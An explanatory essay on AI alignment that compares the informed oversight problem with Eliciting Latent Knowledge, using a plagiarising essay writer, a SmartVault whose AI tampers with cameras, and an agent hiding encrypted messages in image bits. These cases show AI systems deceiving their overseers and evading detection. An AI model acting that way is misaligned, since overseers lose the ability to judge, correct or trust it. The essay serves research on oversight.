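# Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the Informed Oversight Problem

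## The two problem statements

Informed oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are two open problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Paul Christiano posed the informed oversight problem in March 2016. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed ELK, and was the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. Both problems concern a trained system that has information the people judging its work lack. The two statements are so similar that they may seem to differ only in name.

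Suppose a company trains a system to write essays and pays a teacher to grade them. The system copies an essay from an obscure book, changing enough words that no text search will find a match. The teacher has never come across the book, and the essay reads well, so she gives it a high grade. She would have given it no credit had she known where it came from. Because the system used the book to produce the text, its internal workings contain information about the copying that the teacher lacks.

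The grade matters because the system learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) tries out actions, a person or system (the *overseer*) gives each action a number (the *reward*), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the kinds of action that received high rewards become more common. If copied essays get better grades than original ones, training will produce an agent that copies, even if nobody intends it to.

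For most work, the best available way to train a system is on someone's opinion of what it produces, because nobody can write down what makes an essay good the way a programmer can write down what it means to win at chess. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), the research agenda published in July 2016 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considers two ways to train a system without such a definition. One is to have the system imitate a person. But a system that imitates an engineer may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and learning that could be harder than learning engineering. The other is to have the system do what a trusted person would approve of, given time to think, so that the person only has to judge the work. Christiano had already argued for such "approval-directed" agents,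 and a small version existed in TAMER, a framework W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built in 2009, in which a learner pursues short-term human approval.

Taylor and colleagues point out that the approach works only if a smarter overseer with time to deliberate can adequately judge a simpler system. The teacher is by most measures much smarter than an essay-writing program of 2016, but she still missed the book.

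### Christiano's game of 2016

Christiano described the problem as a game between an agent, A, and an overseer, B. A receives an input x, such as an essay question, and outputs y = A(x), the essay. B reads both and returns a score, B(x, y), which is A's reward. The score is B's estimate of U(x, y), the utility that measures how good the output actually is by the user's standards.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, restates the game with three assumptions: A maximises its reward, B is the stronger of the two, and B has the utility function U and wants to set rewards that bring out A's best effort at maximising U. These assumptions are generous. The problem remains even though they rule out the usual fears, such as a machine that outwits everybody or an operator with bad aims.

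The goal is for A to maximise U as well as it can. If a weak agent writes dull essays because it can't write better ones, the overseer hasn't failed. The overseer fails when A could have done better by the user's standards, and had the information to do so, but the rewards encouraged different behaviour.

When do the rewards point the right way? The condition in Arbital is that B's score be an "efficient" estimate of U relative to A: roughly, that A, with all its information, cannot foresee which way the score will err. Write E_A for an expectation that takes in everything A knows. The condition is then

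E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)] for every output y open to A,

and where it holds, the output with the highest expected reward is also the output with the highest expected utility. The overseer may make plenty of mistakes, so long as A cannot see them coming. Put numbers on the essay case. An original essay is worth 6, and the teacher, who is erratic, gives it 5 or 7 with equal odds. A expects 6, and her erratic marking does no harm. A copied essay is worth 0, and the teacher gives it 9. A can foresee that error, because A has the fact that would correct it. By reward, copying beats writing by 9 to 6. By utility, writing beats copying by 6 to 0.

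The teacher may know more than A about nearly everything and still lack one fact about one essay, so general intelligence does not close this gap. A solution has to change how the game is set up. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that A output a report r along with its action. Training rewards A for making the report informative, even when the report (a list of the books it drew on, for instance) causes the action to lose its high score. Taylor and colleagues also consider letting the overseer examine A's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

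### The problem in MIRI's agenda

Informed oversight is the third of eight research topics in the agenda. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the central observation that an overseer smarter than the system is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They also say that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. Their main example is a system that is meant to learn from human novels to write new ones, but instead plagiarises and uses a simple rewriting scheme to hide the copying. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the plagiarism, but it is hard to know which book to compare the new one with. A purer case is a picture containing a hidden message that the overseer has no effective way to detect.

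The MIRI wording of the task differs a little from the game. Christiano asks for rewards under which A does as well as it can according to U. Taylor and colleagues ask how to train systems to take good actions that an overseer can also assess accurately, so the agent is partly responsible for choosing actions that can be assessed. An agent that wrote only essays any teacher could check would partly meet the MIRI wording, but it might write far worse than it could.

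Taylor and colleagues also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, a problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Christiano and others published the same year. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. A teacher who has time to grade only one essay in a hundred has this problem. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, and it can be difficult even when feedback is not expensive. A teacher with a month for each essay may still miss the obscure book. Taylor and colleagues call informed oversight only "slightly different", and the distinction is blurry in this example, since with enough months the teacher could read every book in the library. It is clearer for the hidden message, where no feasible amount of checking helps.

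The agenda does not define what would count as a solution. Taylor and colleagues concede that nobody yet understood what formal or statistical guarantee would justify confidence in an overseer's assessment. ELK, published five years later, is much more explicit on this point.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues built ELK around a different story. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and complicated machinery for stopping thieves. A camera shows the room. The owner does not know how to operate all the machinery, so she has an AI system do it. The system's core is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good these predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgements.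 A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video scores well.

People judge the videos instead of the plans because many action sequences are far too complicated for a human to follow. Judging by video works until the search finds a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has stolen the real one. These futures look perfect on video, and nothing in the search rules them out.

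Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible, but they are not satisfied with it. Extra sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and the owner would be in a race with her own security system, adding equipment to protect the diamond from the machine that guards it. Sending a person to inspect the vault has the same problem because her report is just another sensor reading. In the worst case, the system, probably along with other AI systems, incapacitates her and writes the report itself. Christiano and colleagues also don't expect the world to avoid building such machines, because somebody will have strong incentives to build them if planning by predicted consequences turns out to work very well.

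*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The paper argues that the predictor could hardly have predicted correctly what a tampered camera will show without in some sense "knowing" that the camera no longer shows the room. The question is also easy for people to understand. To get an answer, the paper adds a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers truthfully, people judging a video that looks good can learn that the diamond is gone and reject the plan without finding out how the theft worked. ELK is the problem of training the reporter to answer with what the predictor knows, rather than with what a human would believe after watching the same video.

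The vault case differs from the essay case in two ways. First, the teacher scored the agent's action, whereas the vault's owner cannot follow the action and instead scores a prediction of what the camera will show after it. Second, the part of the machine that has the missing fact only makes predictions, and a separate search chooses the actions.

### What would count as solving ELK

Christiano and colleagues state the goal in an appendix, in general terms and with no vault in it. They start from an "unaligned benchmark", which is whatever system people would build if they ignored the problem. It consists of an architecture M with adjustable parameters θ, a loss function L that measures how badly the system does its job, and a training algorithm that looks for the parameters with the lowest loss. The job might be predicting video, labelling images or acting for reward in some environment.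 Solving ELK means supplying a modified architecture M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs except that it can also answer a question in natural language once it has produced everything else, and a training procedure for M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation. After training, M⁺ must meet three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
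3. When somebody does ask, it gives no answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer.

ELK includes conditions on running time and loss because a truthful system that was slower or performed worse would lose out to the benchmark, and the people most tempted to take risks would keep using the benchmark. The condition on answers does not require them to be true. If a theft fools the predictor too, the reporter can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition. Christiano's game makes the same allowance by requiring only the best that A can do, so both statements set a standard that depends on what is available to the machine.

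All this depends on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues decline to define. Instead, they list signs that, when all are present, make it very hard to deny that a model knew better. In the vault example, the question is plainly about a thing in the world, the diamond, and the possible answers, yes and no, are very different. The diamond has observable effects that people roughly understand. The model can predict how people use words like "diamond" and "in the room", even in hypothetical cases. The diamond's location affects the model's loss. Some feature of the model's computation tracks the diamond, and the model does well because of that tracking, both in general and on this particular input. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all of these signs, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

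One could object that ELK's goal is only partly formal because it leaves "know" undefined. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* replies that the vagueness has not mattered yet, since the training methods it examines fail in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew. That is fair as far as it goes, and Christiano's 2016 game doesn't define U either. Still, most of the precision in ELK is in the conditions on cost and performance.

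Eliciting Latent Knowledge considers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. Suppose you get up from a chair, and within a minute somebody replaces it with one picked to look identical. A system that tells you the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it has clearly failed, even if the replacement used principles you could not follow. The system does not need to explain those principles. It may even attribute the event to chance, as long as it does not claim that nothing happened to the chair.

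### Who credited whom

Few written links connect the two problems, even though they share an author. MIRI credited Christiano for informed oversight. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues credited MIRI for ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's. They write that MIRI researchers took an interest in that problem long before they themselves did, and that readers who find ELK important owe those researchers "significant epistemic credit". They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but after discussions with other researchers, some of them at MIRI, they decided that the focus differed enough to deserve a new term, and one that would mean more to people in machine learning.

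Eliciting Latent Knowledge lists half a dozen similar problems in its discussion of related work. The list includes "generalizable environmental goals", the problem of how to give a system goals about the world rather than about its sensors, which is section 2.4 of the MIRI agenda. It omits informed oversight, which is section 2.3. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the omission, since Christiano and colleagues also discuss a technical proposal from the same agenda, and one of them had inspired part of it.

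The phrase "informed oversight" appears once in the report's 106 pages, in a footnote that lists nine pieces of writing by Christiano and others. The footnote is attached to a remark that Christiano had spent time exploring obstacles to debate (AI systems argue before a human judge) and amplification (a human delegates parts of a question to AI assistants). The phrase links to a post that Christiano wrote after the March 2016 problem statement and gave almost the same title. In it, he argues that an overseer needs to know what the agent knows. This is very close to the language of ELK, but Christiano and colleagues do not comment on the similarity.

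ARC's own account of how Christiano came to the problem is different. He began with the worry that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. This led him to methods that try to learn what such an agent knows instead of building the agent, where he ran into the difficulty of using a model of the world that people cannot interpret. The account doesn't mention an overseer scoring an agent's work. ARC's announcement of the report also placed ELK next to ontology identification "and other similar statements". An omission is weak evidence, though, because authors leave out their own earlier work for many reasons, including that the connection seems too obvious to mention.

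That leaves three possible answers. ELK may be informed oversight under a new name, since the copied essay and the missing diamond both involve an output that looks good and a machine that has information the judge would need to see what is wrong with it. Or ELK may be a generalisation of informed oversight. The 2016 overseer needed whatever bears on how good an action is, whereas a reporter has to answer any clear question about the world. Christiano and colleagues add that their statement carries over almost verbatim to reinforcement-learning agents, which would make the essay writer a special case. Or ELK may be a different problem that happens to share an author. The teacher and the vault's owner each lack a fact they would understand at once if told, but the owner's predictor may not represent the world in terms of diamonds. It may represent only what is at each point in space, or something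 stranger. Someone would then have to translate that representation into terms the owner understands, a step that the 2016 problem does not include.

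## What the overseer is assumed to know

In Christiano's 2016 game, an agent that cares only about its score will also do its best for the user if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. In most of his work on informed oversight over the next few years, Christiano tried to meet that condition. ELK starts from the possibility that it can't be met with acceptable tradeoffs.

### Why equal knowledge would be enough

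Write K_A for everything A knows when it picks an output, and K_B for everything B knows when it gives the score. Suppose that B's score is its honest expectation of the utility,

B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | K_B],

and that K_B includes all of K_A. Suppose also that A and B would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. To work out what score to expect, A has to average over the extra things B might know. By a standard rule of probability, the law of total expectation, averaging a better-informed estimate in this way gives back the estimate A would have made itself:

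E[B(x, y) | K_A] = E[ E[U(x, y) | K_B] | K_A ] = E[U(x, y) | K_A].

This holds for every output, so B's score is an "efficient" estimate in Arbital's sense, and seeking the score is the same as seeking U.

Suppose A has to choose between a safe action, worth 0.6 for certain, and a risky one, worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. If neither A nor B knows how the risky action will turn out, B scores the safe action 0.6 and the risky one 0.7. A picks the risky one, which is the right choice given what they know. Now suppose only B learns how the risky action will turn out. B will score it either 1 or 0, but A can't tell which, so A expects a score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and still picks the risky action. A gets nothing three times in ten, but it could not have done better with the information it had.

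When A knows something that B does not, A can choose the worse action. Suppose A computes that the risky action is worth 0 this time. B has not computed this and still scores it at 0.7, so A takes it over the safe action, which is worth 0.6. A can also pass over a risky action that is better than the safe one. If the safe action is worth 0.8 and A computes that the risky one is worth 1, B still scores the risky one at 0.7, so A plays safe and the user loses 0.2.

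Suppose again that the safe action is worth 0.6, and that A always knows in advance how the risky one will turn out. A picks the risky action every time, because it always scores 0.7. Over many choices the user gets 0.7 on average, the same as she would from an agent that knew nothing. An agent that used its knowledge for her would switch to the safe action whenever the risky one was going to fail, for an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. So as long as B has the odds right, A's private knowledge is merely wasted. But B has the odds right only if the risky actions it sees are a fair sample. An agent that makes its own options, as an essay writer does, may find that worthless ones are easier to make and look just as good. It will then produce more of them, and fewer than seven in ten of its options will work.

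B knows enough to oversee A adequately if nothing A knows would change B's estimate of U. B does not need to know everything in A's workings. For example, a teacher can grade an essay written by a program without knowing which words the program considered and rejected.

### Why a cleverer overseer may still not know

Two people with the same evidence can know different things because one has done a calculation that the other has not. Most readers learned enough arithmetic at school to work out whether 113327 is prime, for example, but few know the answer. Such facts are *logical facts*, which follow from what one already knows but still have to be computed. The ideal reasoners of probability theory have computed them all, so any two with the same evidence would know the same things. Real reasoners compute a tiny fraction, and a brilliant overseer may well compute different ones from a mediocre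 agent.

Arbital illustrates this with a Sudoku that has many solutions. U assigns a high value to a partly filled grid if someone could complete it. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its solution. B is the better solver and can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match A's fragment, so B can't use them to judge whether the fragment can be completed. A knows that it can be, but only because A started from a full solution that B would need extraordinary luck to find. Given only the fragment, A might have been as stuck as B.

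Letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output would close the gap in principle, since B could then use everything A used. But as Arbital notes, B would have to understand something about how A's mind is built, and a solution that worked for almost any kind of agent would be better. That understanding would be hard to get for a neural network, whose thought processes are long lists of numbers that nobody designed.

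### Building an overseer that knows more

Christiano's plan was to build the overseer partly out of AI. ALBA, his explicit proposal for training an aligned AI, and iterated amplification, a later form of the same idea, both work in rounds. A person first oversees the training of an agent weaker than she is. She then uses several copies of that agent as assistants, splitting hard questions among them and combining their answers. The person and her assistants are slower than a single agent but more capable, and together they oversee the training of the next agent, whose copies become the assistants for the following round. At every step the overseer is meant to be somewhat stronger than the agent it trains. Christiano and colleagues describe the hope behind such schemes as training AI only on tasks that people can repeatedly divide into subtasks until a human can evaluate the smallest ones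 directly.

An overseer made of many copies of an agent takes more compute to run than the agent does. Christiano thought this was tolerable because the overseer doesn't have to score everything. If scoring an action takes ten times as much compute as the agent uses to choose it, the overseer has to score fewer than one in ten actions to use less compute than the agent overall, and the agent has to learn from those scores.

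A stronger overseer may still not know what the agent knows, a problem Christiano discusses in his later post on informed oversight. His main example is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a sequence of bits can look harmless but do serious damage. For rewards to discourage the agent from causing trouble, the overseer must be able to detect any trouble the agent causes deliberately. Seeing everything the agent sees is not enough if the agent understands more of it.

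In an online discussion that ran alongside his 2018 and 2019 posts, a commenter asked Christiano why the overseer shouldn't give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano describes the drawback of that policy in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. His example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. You can approve the design and see whether it works, or you can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for you.

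He told the commenter that amplification might not recover those things. By the time the overseer had grown strong enough to understand one useful action, the agents it was training would be proposing others it did not understand. He also doubted that anyone could apply the rule, since any real action has many consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't. The alternative is to approve whatever has worked before, but then the agent may know why something that appeared to work was bad.

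The commenter guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because it lacked memory. The agent retains lessons from every past training example, while the overseer judges each action from a fixed state of knowledge. The commenter suggested that giving the overseer the training data too might help. Christiano agreed that access to the data was a reason to think the problem might be soluble. But the agent had learned from the data through *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each of which slightly improves its performance. He wrote that it was "very non-obvious" whether an overseer who studied the same data by more explicit methods would learn everything the agent had.

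### A definition of being better informed

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define the overseer that all this required. He considered when a question-answering system (O), such as a person with a team of AI assistants, is better informed than some other computation (C). He called this property "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

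We can ask O what it believes, but C may not answer questions, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it. One way is to assume that C is trying to achieve something. If C plays chess, we can assume that it wants to win and infer from its moves what it must think of the position. Another way is to see how C's behaviour depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 when given 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, we can say that C "knows" the number is prime. Christiano requires O to match the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C. He admits that "reasonable" is the most informal part of the definition, but roughly it means that the method must not do the hard computation itself.

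It would be natural to call O better informed if it were more accurate than C on every question, but nobody could meet that standard. Even a person who learns a true fact will usually move some of her other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead brings in a third party, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, *dominates* another, 𝔼², from the third party's point of view if

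𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. In words, she goes on trusting the first set whatever she learns about what the two sets contain. If she hears that the first puts X at about 10 and the second puts it at about 50, she expects about 10.

O *epistemically dominates* C if O's stated beliefs dominate, in this sense, the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. No fixed system could do this for every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. So Christiano considers a family of systems, O[C], whose power grows with the complexity of C. The family is *ascription universal* if O[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He is mainly interested in families where O[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's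 program with a modest slowdown.

The risky action shows how this connects with the 2016 game. Let O be the overseer, C the agent and X the utility of the action. The third party learns that the overseer expects 0.7 and that the agent has computed 0. If she trusts the agent's calculation, she will expect 0, so the overseer does not dominate the agent. When the overseer does dominate, learning the agent's beliefs would never lead her to correct the overseer. This is the premise of the 2016 argument, extended from the value of an action to every question.

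The standard is demanding even if the overseer, O, can ignore any reasoning that it has no grounds to trust. Christiano illustrates this with a computation that searches through many simple programs for one that labels a set of training images well, then runs that program on a new image. The program's success on the training images is a reason to trust it, even if nobody understands how it works. O therefore cannot ignore the program's method and has to understand everything the method implies about the new image. Gradient descent is a search of this kind on a vast scale.

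*Towards formalizing universality* considers some cases of how a team of people might keep up with the winning program. Suppose the program makes deductions from a few axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. The team can follow the deductions and see that the axioms predict the training data well. That is evidence for the axioms, and from them the team can derive everything the program believes. But suppose the program instead simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. The team can confirm the physics in the same way and still not know what the atoms imply about Alice and Bob. Christiano suggests searching for "bridging" hypotheses that connect the atoms to facts about people, and favouring those that explain more of what the team already knows about people.

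The 2016 statement lacked this translation step. By 2019, two years before ELK, Christiano's work on overseers included it, but only as one hard case among several.

Christiano's 2019 definition states precisely what an overseer would need, but he did not claim to have found a universal system. The practical candidates he lists include debates between AI systems that share the network's internal activations, and teams with tools for interpreting networks. He thought none of them was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. The definition also depends on whose expectations 𝔼 represents. A universal system must know every fact that this person knows, so engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well while the users, who have other beliefs, disagree.

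### Informed oversight and inner optimisers

The commenter who had asked about low scores also asked a more basic question, whether informed oversight was "just another name" for the problem of inner optimisers or a way of solving it. An *inner optimiser* is a model produced by training that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may not be the goal its trainers intended. The commenter thought other techniques were supposed to deal with this problem, such as adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make a model behave badly and then train the model on them. The original example had been about plagiarised art, which did not look like a catastrophe.

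Christiano answered that informed oversight means finding out whatever the agent knows that bears on whether a proposed action is good. Trainers need this to give rewards that encourage the right behaviour. They also need it for adversarial training, because they can't train a model out of unacceptable behaviour they don't recognise. When the commenter later asked whether informed oversight was entirely a part of adversarial training, Christiano said no, because it also mattered for getting good behaviour from ordinary reinforcement learning. So he thought a defence against inner optimisers would require informed oversight, but that trainers would need it even if no inner optimiser ever appeared.

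He also explained why he did not call it transparency. Researchers use that word for many techniques with many purposes, and he thought it was not obvious that a solution would look like any of them. In a related discussion about universality, someone asked him whether an overseer would have to reverse-engineer a model completely. He answered that the overseer needs to learn what facts the model "knows", which is less than fully understanding what the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It probably "knows" nothing that you don't, even though running it is far easier than designing a linear model by hand.

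The commenter still wanted a story in which something went badly wrong, so Christiano described a person who wants an AI to protect them from attack and rewards it when it looks as if nobody attacked them. The AI searches for actions after which the person will conclude that they were not attacked, and it finds that it can undermine the means by which they would have noticed an attack. The SmartVault example is almost the same story, with a diamond as the thing to be protected.

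This supports the view that ELK is the older problem under a new name. Before ELK had a name, Christiano already used "informed oversight" for the task of learning what a model knows, and explained the danger with a machine that defeats its owner's sensors. One difference is that he presented informed oversight here as a necessary component of amplification. In ELK, amplification is one of several methods people might try, and the question is whether any of them succeeds.

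### When gradient descent learns more cheaply than people

The assumptions in Eliciting Latent Knowledge almost all favor amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI assistants are honest and describe what they find as well as they can, although nobody knows how to train such assistants safely. They do so because Christiano had come to think that the most severe difficulties with amplification and debate remain even when everything else goes well.

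In the vault, honest assistants would help a human operator understand the world better. She could then run the machinery in ways she otherwise couldn't, and say what really happened in the resulting videos. Her answers would be training data for the reporter. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to designing an experiment. The assistants would make this much faster.

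The counterexample in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is headed "gradient descent is more efficient than science". The predictor learned its picture of the world through gradient descent, which keeps whatever changes improve its predictions, while people improve theirs through changes they understand. Either process might be more efficient for a particular kind of knowledge, so training assistants that can teach people everything the predictor knows could plausibly take far more computation than training the predictor itself.

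AlphaFold, for example, is an AI system that predicts the shape into which a protein will fold. Training a model that can explain, step by step, why a given protein takes the shape it does could well be much more expensive than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

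The amount of computation matters because a solution to ELK should be competitive, meaning that it needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the predictor's. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the predictor costs $100 million to train, and that assistants who could pass on all its knowledge would cost $1 billion. An owner who spends $110 million gets only part of that knowledge. She and her assistants build the best picture of the world that they can understand and afford, and the reporter may learn to answer from that picture. As far as they can tell, it answers every training question correctly. Such a reporter is still a human simulator, although the human it simulates knows much more. If the vault tampers with the camera in a way that their picture doesn't cover, the reporter will say that the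 diamond is safe.

This is an argument that gradient descent could outrun assisted science in this way. Christiano and colleagues offer no experiment or proof that it does. They don't need one under the rules of ARC's builder-breaker game, where a method fails if it fails in any plausible world.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves the builder, the side that proposes methods, a possible reply. Somebody might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, which would defeat the counterexample, but the report finds no way to make that argument. For any feature of the world, the builder can ask whether people could have learned about it in some particular way, and the breaker can answer no. It isn't clear how the builder would catch the breaker in a contradiction. That makes the counterexample hard to refute, but for the same reason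 it is little evidence about what real networks will know. The argument would also have to address efficiency, since science that needed ten times the resources to reach the same knowledge would not meet ELK's conditions. The builder needs something close to what Christiano had hoped to find in 2019, an overseer that is only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees and still knows everything that computation knows.

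People who have the trained predictor do not have to rediscover its knowledge from nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare them to people who live in a simulation and receive its code from the aliens running it, along with a computer powerful enough to run it. Working out the rules unaided might take civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation step forward and match its parts to familiar things, and they might finish in a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that. They want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model of the world they could be given, even if nobody ever had time to carry out the procedure.

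The 2016 result that an overseer with the relevant knowledge gives the right incentives still holds, and it is consistent with ELK. But there is no longer reason to expect an overseer to have that knowledge merely because it is smarter and has more time and honest help. The knowledge may have to come from the trained system itself. When only A had computed that the risky action was worth 0, B did not need to be able to repeat the calculation. If B had been told the result and had some reason to believe it, B would have lowered its score for the risky action from 0.7 to 0, and A would have chosen the safe action.

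## The 2016 counterexamples: plagiarism, hidden messages and an oracle game

In the example of the risky action, A's only advantage was a calculation that B had not done. In three cases from 2016, A knows how it made its output while B sees only the result, and this advantage is harder to remove. Christiano used plagiarism and a game with an oracle. Taylor and colleagues discussed plagiarism and a message hidden in a picture.

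### Plagiarism

In Christiano's version, A writes original critical analyses and can draw on a library so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it when scoring an essay. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the system writes novels.

This difference affects what B can look for. A critic is supposed to use books, so B can't mark A down just for opening one. B has to decide whether A built on someone's argument or copied it. But A consults the library while it works, so someone could record which books it opens. The novel-writing system was exposed to its sources during training, and whatever it retains of them is spread across the network's parameters, so there may be no record of which old novel a new chapter came from.

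In both versions, B can judge quality by reading the work, but needs the right book to judge originality. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and carefully comparing the work with one book takes two hours. Without the title, B could need up to 20,000 hours to find the source, or about ten years of full-time work.

Reading ten times faster would shorten that search from ten years to one, but greater skill as a critic would not shorten it, so plagiarism is hard to detect because of the time the search takes.

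### Hidden messages

A digital picture typically stores the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. Changing the last digit shifts the brightness by one step, which is too little for anyone to see. A picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high has three million of these last digits, enough to hold 375,000 characters of text, or a short novel.

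Taylor and colleagues imagine that A's job is to draw cats and B's job is to make sure A doesn't use these digits to send messages to a third party, C. If A draws as intended, the digits are random. But C has published a *public key*, which anybody can use to encrypt a message that only C can read, because only C has the matching private key. A encrypts a message with the public key and writes the result into the last digits.

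Text encrypted by a suitable method looks like a series of coin flips to anyone without the private key. B can't expose A by guessing the message and encrypting the guess, because good methods mix random numbers into the encryption, so the same message comes out differently each time. A couldn't decrypt the picture either, and knows the message only because A put it there. But A still has the random numbers it used. Given those numbers and the message, B could repeat the encryption and compare the result with the picture digit by digit.

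MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* suggests that even a system below human level might be able to hide messages, because embedding a message may take polynomial time while detecting it takes exponential time. Suppose that A needs n³ steps to embed a message with a key of length n, and B needs 2ⁿ steps to detect it. Doubling the key from 100 to 200 digits multiplies A's work by 8 and B's by 2¹⁰⁰. If B became a million times faster, it could handle a key only about 20 digits longer.

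This argument relies on the encryption being secure. Cryptographers believe the best methods are secure but have not proved it, so a brilliant overseer might find a flaw. Taylor and colleagues call the example "somewhat less plausible" than plagiarism and use it because it makes the difficulty clear. Whether models can hide information in their outputs is still an open question in general. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists it among the questions researchers should try to settle mathematically.

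Arbital notes that B has to give pictures with and without hidden messages the same score, since it can't tell them apart. If the score is high, A gets rewarded for pictures that contain messages, and if it is low, A gets nothing for leaving messages out.

Arbital also has a simpler version of the case. It uses a *one-way function* O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. An example is SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 binary digits. A has to output a string that is not O(111x) for any short string x, and is meant to do this by flipping coins. A could instead pick x at random and output O(111x), and B would not be able to tell.

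Arbital considers a remedy in which B rewards A for choosing its output in a provably random way. For the pictures, B could flip the coins itself and have A copy the results into the last digits. B would then know where each of those digits came from, and A could not hide a message in them. This works because the values of the digits don't matter as long as they are random. Arbital notes that the remedy does not seem to generalise to problems very different from this one. It would not work for essays, for example, because an essay's quality depends on the writer's choices, and choosing the words at random would produce gibberish.

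### The oracle game

In Christiano's oracle game, even a brilliant overseer can't break the code. An *oracle* here is a black box that anyone can query with a string of binary digits to get another string back. Nobody can look inside, so only the number of queries a player needs matters.

The oracle, O, returns a string of the same length as the one it receives. A gets an input x of length n and has to find a string y of length 10n such that O(y) begins with x. Such a y is worth 1, unless it equals O(zxx) for some string z of length 8n, in which case it is worth 0. Here zxx means z followed by two copies of x, so it has 8n + n + n = 10n digits.

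If n = 20 and O has no regularities that A can exploit, A has to try one y after another. Each y has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of giving a string that begins with the right 20 digits, so an honest search takes about a million queries.

The cheat takes one oracle query. A picks any 160-digit z, asks the oracle for O(zxx) and outputs the answer as y. This y passes only if O(O(zxx)) begins with x, so the cheat depends on the oracle having that property. O can otherwise be arbitrarily irregular.

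B can check with a single query that O(y) begins with x, but both the honest answer and the cheat pass this check. To show that y came from the cheat, B has to find z. A blind search could require trying up to 2¹⁶⁰ strings, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Even if B could make a million times as many queries as before, the search would still take about 10⁴² times as long as B's whole budget allowed. Insight does not help either, because B can learn about O only from its answers.

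The rewards strongly favour cheating when queries are scarce. An agent that can make a thousand queries will find an honest answer about once in a thousand attempts, so honest search earns it an average of 0.001, while cheating earns 1 every time. An agent that can make ten million queries will almost always find an honest answer, but it still does better by cheating if it has any reason to limit its queries. B may suspect this and score every answer 0, but then A has no reason to search honestly.

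### Cheaper to produce than to detect

In all three cases, the bad action is much easier for A to produce than for B to detect, but B could expose it with information about how A made the output. The teacher needs the title of the book, the person checking pictures needs the message and the random numbers, and the overseer in the oracle game needs z. Once B has this information, it is easy to check.

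The size of the gap varies widely. The teacher needs up to 10,000 times as long without the title as with it, which is slow but imaginable. In the oracle game the factor is 2¹⁶⁰, and it grows exponentially with n. Real cases of hard-to-spot bad work could lie anywhere in between, and the examples do not show how common the extreme ones are.

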